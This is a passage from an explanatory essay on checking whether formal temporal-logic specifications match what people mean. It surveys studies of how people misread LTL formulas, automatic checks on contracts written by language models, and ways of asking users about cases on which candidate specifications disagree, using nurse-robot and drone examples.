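*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tested whether making people work through examples would help them. Its 55 participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid". Two of the three groups had to draw three winning paths that obeyed the specification before answering "valid", or one losing path that obeyed it before answering "invalid". One of these groups also got automatic feedback on whether its paths obeyed the specification. The groups that drew paths scored 66% without feedback and 67% with it, not significantly different from the control group's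 62%. Drawing roughly doubled the time people spent.

The paths drawn by the group without feedback help explain why. People who approved a faulty specification tended to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They understood the rule well enough to follow it, but three winning paths don't show that every path the specification allows will win. One participant instead imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and checked whether the specification could stop it from getting caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to search for such edge cases, and wonder whether lawyers or forensic accountants would do better than logicians.

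Both studies used an abstract game, a single session and many complete beginners, so the percentages don't carry over to a town's panel. The panel's task is probably harder, because the participants knew exactly what counted as winning, while the panel would have to judge whether a formula matches what they mean by "properly consulted".

### Single cases are easier

People find it easier to judge one history than to judge everything a formula permits. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the research in *Little Tricky Logic* after a roboticist made a mistake in a talk about linear temporal logic and nobody in a fairly knowledgeable audience objected. They asked students and researchers to translate formulas into English and English into formulas. The 29 researchers got 15% of the translations into English wrong and 28% of the translations into formulas. Two groups of students both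 did worse, with error rates of 23–24% into English and 47% into formulas.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always", which made a rule meant for the whole run apply only at the start. About half of one class and 9 of 11 students from a later one misread LTL's strong "until" as the weak version. If an engineer writes the strong formula for the nurse's rule, a colleague could therefore approve it after misreading it as the weak one.

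Later surveys by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, tested a third task, deciding whether a given history satisfies a given formula. The table shows the share of wrong answers. The groups answered different sets of questions, so the useful comparison is across each row.

| Group | Judge one history | Put a formula into English | Write a formula |
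|---|---|---|---|
| Students of autonomous agents, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Students of autonomous agents, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers at a symposium on temporal logic | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Engineering students, before a lecture on LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| Engineering students, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

Even the researchers wrote a third of their formulas incorrectly. The nurse would have an easier job than anyone in the table, because she doesn't need to work out what the formula permits. A computer can show her a history the formula permits, and she only has to decide whether she would accept it.

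Training is a reasonable way to help the people who write formulas, such as a town's engineers, but the town can hardly ask its residents to practise too. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online tutor that builds its wrong answer options from known misconceptions, so each mistake indicates what the learner probably misunderstood. By April 2025, about 254 users had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong.

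### What automatic checks can catch

Some faults can be found before anybody bothers the panel. The method that Lahiri describes, which caught the specification that an empty list always satisfied, needs only examples of inputs and outputs:

1. Collect correct examples. For the common elements of 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct output is 2, 3.
2. Check that the specification accepts every correct output. If it doesn't, it is too strict.
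3. Change each output so that it is wrong, for instance to an empty list, and count how many of the wrong outputs the specification rejects. If it accepts many, it is too loose.

This check works before anyone has written the program. In one evaluation, it exposed three specifications that people had mislabelled and two that copying errors had made inconsistent. It can't find a fault that none of the examples covers, and the altered outputs have to resemble mistakes that a person or a model would make.

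Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, apply the same idea to both halves of a program's contract. The precondition states which inputs the program accepts, and the postcondition states what must be true of the output. Each half gets one score for accepting what it should and another for rejecting what it should. In their example, a program swaps upper and lower case and leaves other characters alone. A language model wrote a contract for it that excludes inputs such as "+", which the program handles correctly. For lower-case letters, the contract requires only that the result be some capital letter, so turning "b" into "Q" would be allowed. A verifier accepted this contract because the program satisfies it. The four scores show that the precondition is too strict and the postcondition too loose, so a coding agent can use them to decide what to repair.

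Such contracts are common. Of 14,936 contracts that passed the verifier, 22.7% had no postcondition at all. Only 35.6% both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs. Two older tools that don't use language models wrote about 5% of these contracts, and six language models wrote the rest. Several of those models are old, so current ones may do better, but the verifier would still accept a contract that guarantees nothing from any of them. However, *Spec-Harness* takes its correct answers from an existing reference program. It can detect a contract that describes this program badly, but if the program itself does the wrong thing, a contract that describes it perfectly still gets the top score.

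When there are no examples and no program, developers can ask a model for many translations and keep the most common one. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this fails. The task was to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or to return −1 if there is no such position. Of 30 translations by one model, 5 were correct, but 8 shared a formula that always allows −1 as an answer. Voting therefore picks the wrong formula, and a larger sample would make that result more likely. Checking whether two translations agree doesn't help either. If two are drawn independently at these frequencies, both will be that wrong formula about 7% of the time and both will be correct about 3% of the time.

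The translations aren't independent witnesses, because they come from a model with the same training and the same habits. If it tends to read "until" as weak, or to forget what happens when an exception applies, it will do so again and again. Dai and colleagues try to break these habits by changing the language:

1. The model writes a batch of translations in ordinary logic.
2. A program cuts them into fragments and turns the fragments into the vocabulary of a new formal language. It does this twice, cutting in different places, so that each original translation has a different structure in the two languages.
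3. The model translates the request again, separately in each language.
4. A solver accepts the result only if it can prove that the two new translations mean the same.

The model can't easily copy the structure of a familiar mistake from one language to the other. On two sets of programming problems, the share of accepted specifications that were correct was 12.0% and 42.9% higher than with the best competing method. Disagreement between the two languages can also expose an ambiguous request. But the method mostly targets mistakes in how the model expresses a request. If the model misunderstands the request itself, it can probably express the misunderstanding in both languages. A model that takes the nurse to mean the weak "until" may write two formulas that look very different, but the solver will prove them equivalent.

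Lahiri's view that only the user can settle whether a specification is correct still holds after all these improvements. Automatic checks can show that a specification is empty, inconsistent or unusual, so the user can focus on the questions that need their attention.

### Asking about the cases on which candidates disagree

One way to use that attention well is to keep several candidate specifications and let the person choose between them without reading any. For the nurse's robot, the engineers keep the strong and the weak "until", and a computer proceeds as follows:

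1. It searches for a history that satisfies one formula and violates the other. If none exists, the formulas mean the same and there is nothing to ask.
2. Here it finds the history in which the robot waits outside and no nurse ever comes, which only the weak formula allows.
3. It describes the history to the nurse and asks whether the robot behaved correctly.
4. If she says yes, it discards the strong formula. If she says no, it discards the weak one.

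The question has to make clear to the nurse that she is judging the robot. If she is asked whether this history is acceptable, she may well say no, because a patient was left alone. The computer would then keep the strong formula, though the robot did nothing wrong.

With more candidates, the computer repeats the procedure. A series of n yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ candidates, so the computer needs at least log₂ k answers to be able to reach any of k candidates. If the candidates are equally likely, the average number of answers is also at least log₂ k, however the questions are chosen. The nurse's sentence left seven points open. With two options for each, there are 128 candidates, so she has to give at least seven answers. Seven are enough if every case splits the remaining candidates in half, but she could need 127 if every case eliminates only one.

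Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, automate this for a version of LTL with finite histories. Their program lists all formulas up to a certain size, keeps those that fit the user's answers so far, and presents a history that its current top candidate and another formula classify differently. In their example, a user wants a robot to deliver each object before it picks up the next. When the program's top candidate requires only that a delivery follows every pickup, it presents a history in which the robot picks up twice and then delivers once. The user rejects this history, so the program discards that formula. The run takes 16 answers, or 20 without an initial hint from the user in ordinary language.

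When the program compared all rival formulas, it found the right one every time across 36 test formulas. After ten starting examples, it needed an average of 6.2 more questions when a history could be any sequence of events, and 2.5 when the history had to be possible in a particular environment. The tests had up to 5.1 million candidates. Identifying one formula among that many distinct, equally likely candidates would take at least 22 answers on average, but many of the listed formulas mean the same thing, and most tests involved fewer candidates. Another program that knew the target formula answered the questions, so the study doesn't show how well this works with people.

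There is a little evidence from programming. TiCoder, a system Lahiri describes, generates several versions of a program and asks the user about an example on which the versions differ. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. Residents judging drones might gain less, because developers are used to thinking in examples and the study's tasks had clear answers.

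### When the choice goes wrong

Roy and Huang can guarantee success only if the right formula is on the list. Suppose the nurse wants the robot to wait ten minutes for a nurse and then bring the medicine in anyway. When asked, she rejects the robot that waits outside forever, so the computer discards the weak formula. Only the strong formula remains, and it contradicts what she wants even though she answered every question correctly, because it also forbids the robot to go in without a nurse.

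More questions of the same kind wouldn't reveal this. Both formulas forbid the robot to enter before a nurse comes, so the computer never asks about a robot that does. The engineers also need to ask about some cases on which all the candidates agree. Roy and Huang's program can end by testing the specification on fresh histories, which can include such cases. If a specification misjudges more than 5% of cases, 59 random ones have more than a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. But 59 questions are a lot to ask of a nurse, and a random sample will seldom include the rare emergencies she cares about most.

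Her answers also have to be stable. In the kidney study, people departed from their usual answer to one controversial pair about 14% of the time, and cases that separate plausible readings are likely to be controversial too. At that rate, the chance that all seven answers match her usual view is 0.86⁷, or about 35%, and a single stray answer can permanently rule out the right formula. Asking about each case three times and taking the majority answer raises the chance to about 68%, but takes 21 questions. This assumes that she considers the case afresh each time instead of repeating an answer she remembers. It may be better to discard a candidate formula only after her answers to two different cases contradict it.

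*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) considers labelled examples error-prone and proposes multiple-choice questions about a program's behaviour instead. Asked what the robot should do if nobody comes, the nurse could choose between waiting, going in after ten minutes and calling someone. This also takes fewer questions, since four answers could separate 128 candidates if each question has four options. A "none of these" option would let her report that the right reading is missing.

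### What to show people

Translating the formula back into English seems the most natural check, and it can expose a condition that a language model invented. It works least well when the original sentence was ambiguous. The obvious English for both the strong and the weak formula is "the robot stays out until a nurse arrives", which is almost exactly what the nurse said, so she would approve either one. The translator has to know that the formulas differ and state the difference, for example by adding "and a nurse must come" for the strong one. Literal translation by a program can also be hard to understand. The LTL tutor turns one short formula into "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", which Prasad and colleagues themselves call confusing.

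Worked examples are easier to understand than formulas. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that generates examples of what a formula allows. Even with their background in logic, its developers found it useful for noticing gaps between their formulas and their intentions. That is encouraging, though it is only their impression. The paths people drew in the capture-the-flag experiment suggest that examples in which everything goes well can make a faulty rule look safe.

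Counterexamples avoid this, but a computer can produce one only if somebody has written down what must not happen, as with the conflicts and purposes in the care robot's rules. When nobody has, the engineers can look for behaviour that barely satisfies the specification. Hurley and colleagues suggest finding it with the robustness scores of signal temporal logic. For the drone town, this might be a drone that flies over the same street all night at exactly 50 decibels, or one that hovers 201 metres from the school. A resident who was happy with "at most 50 decibels" may object when she sees the first. Extreme examples alone could make any specification look terrible, so she should probably see some ordinary flights as well.

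A panel adds the difficulty that its members may disagree about a case. Suppose three panellists each favour a different rule for night flights, and the engineers keep all three as candidates:

| | Loud flight with medicine | Quiet flight with a parcel | Loud flight with a parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora: allow everything | yes | yes | yes |
| Emil: medicine only | yes | no | no |
| Farah: quiet flights only | no | yes | no |
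| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the computer asks about the medicine first and the quiet parcel second, majorities eliminate Farah's rule and then Emil's. Dora's rule wins, although two of the three panellists reject the loud parcel flights it allows. If the computer starts with the loud parcel and then asks about the medicine, Emil's rule wins. The outcome depends on the order of the questions, which nobody on the panel chose. The engineers can avoid this by putting all three flights to a vote before they discard any rule. They would then see that none of the three proposed rules fits the verdicts, but that a rule nobody on the panel had proposed, "medicine or quiet", fits them all.
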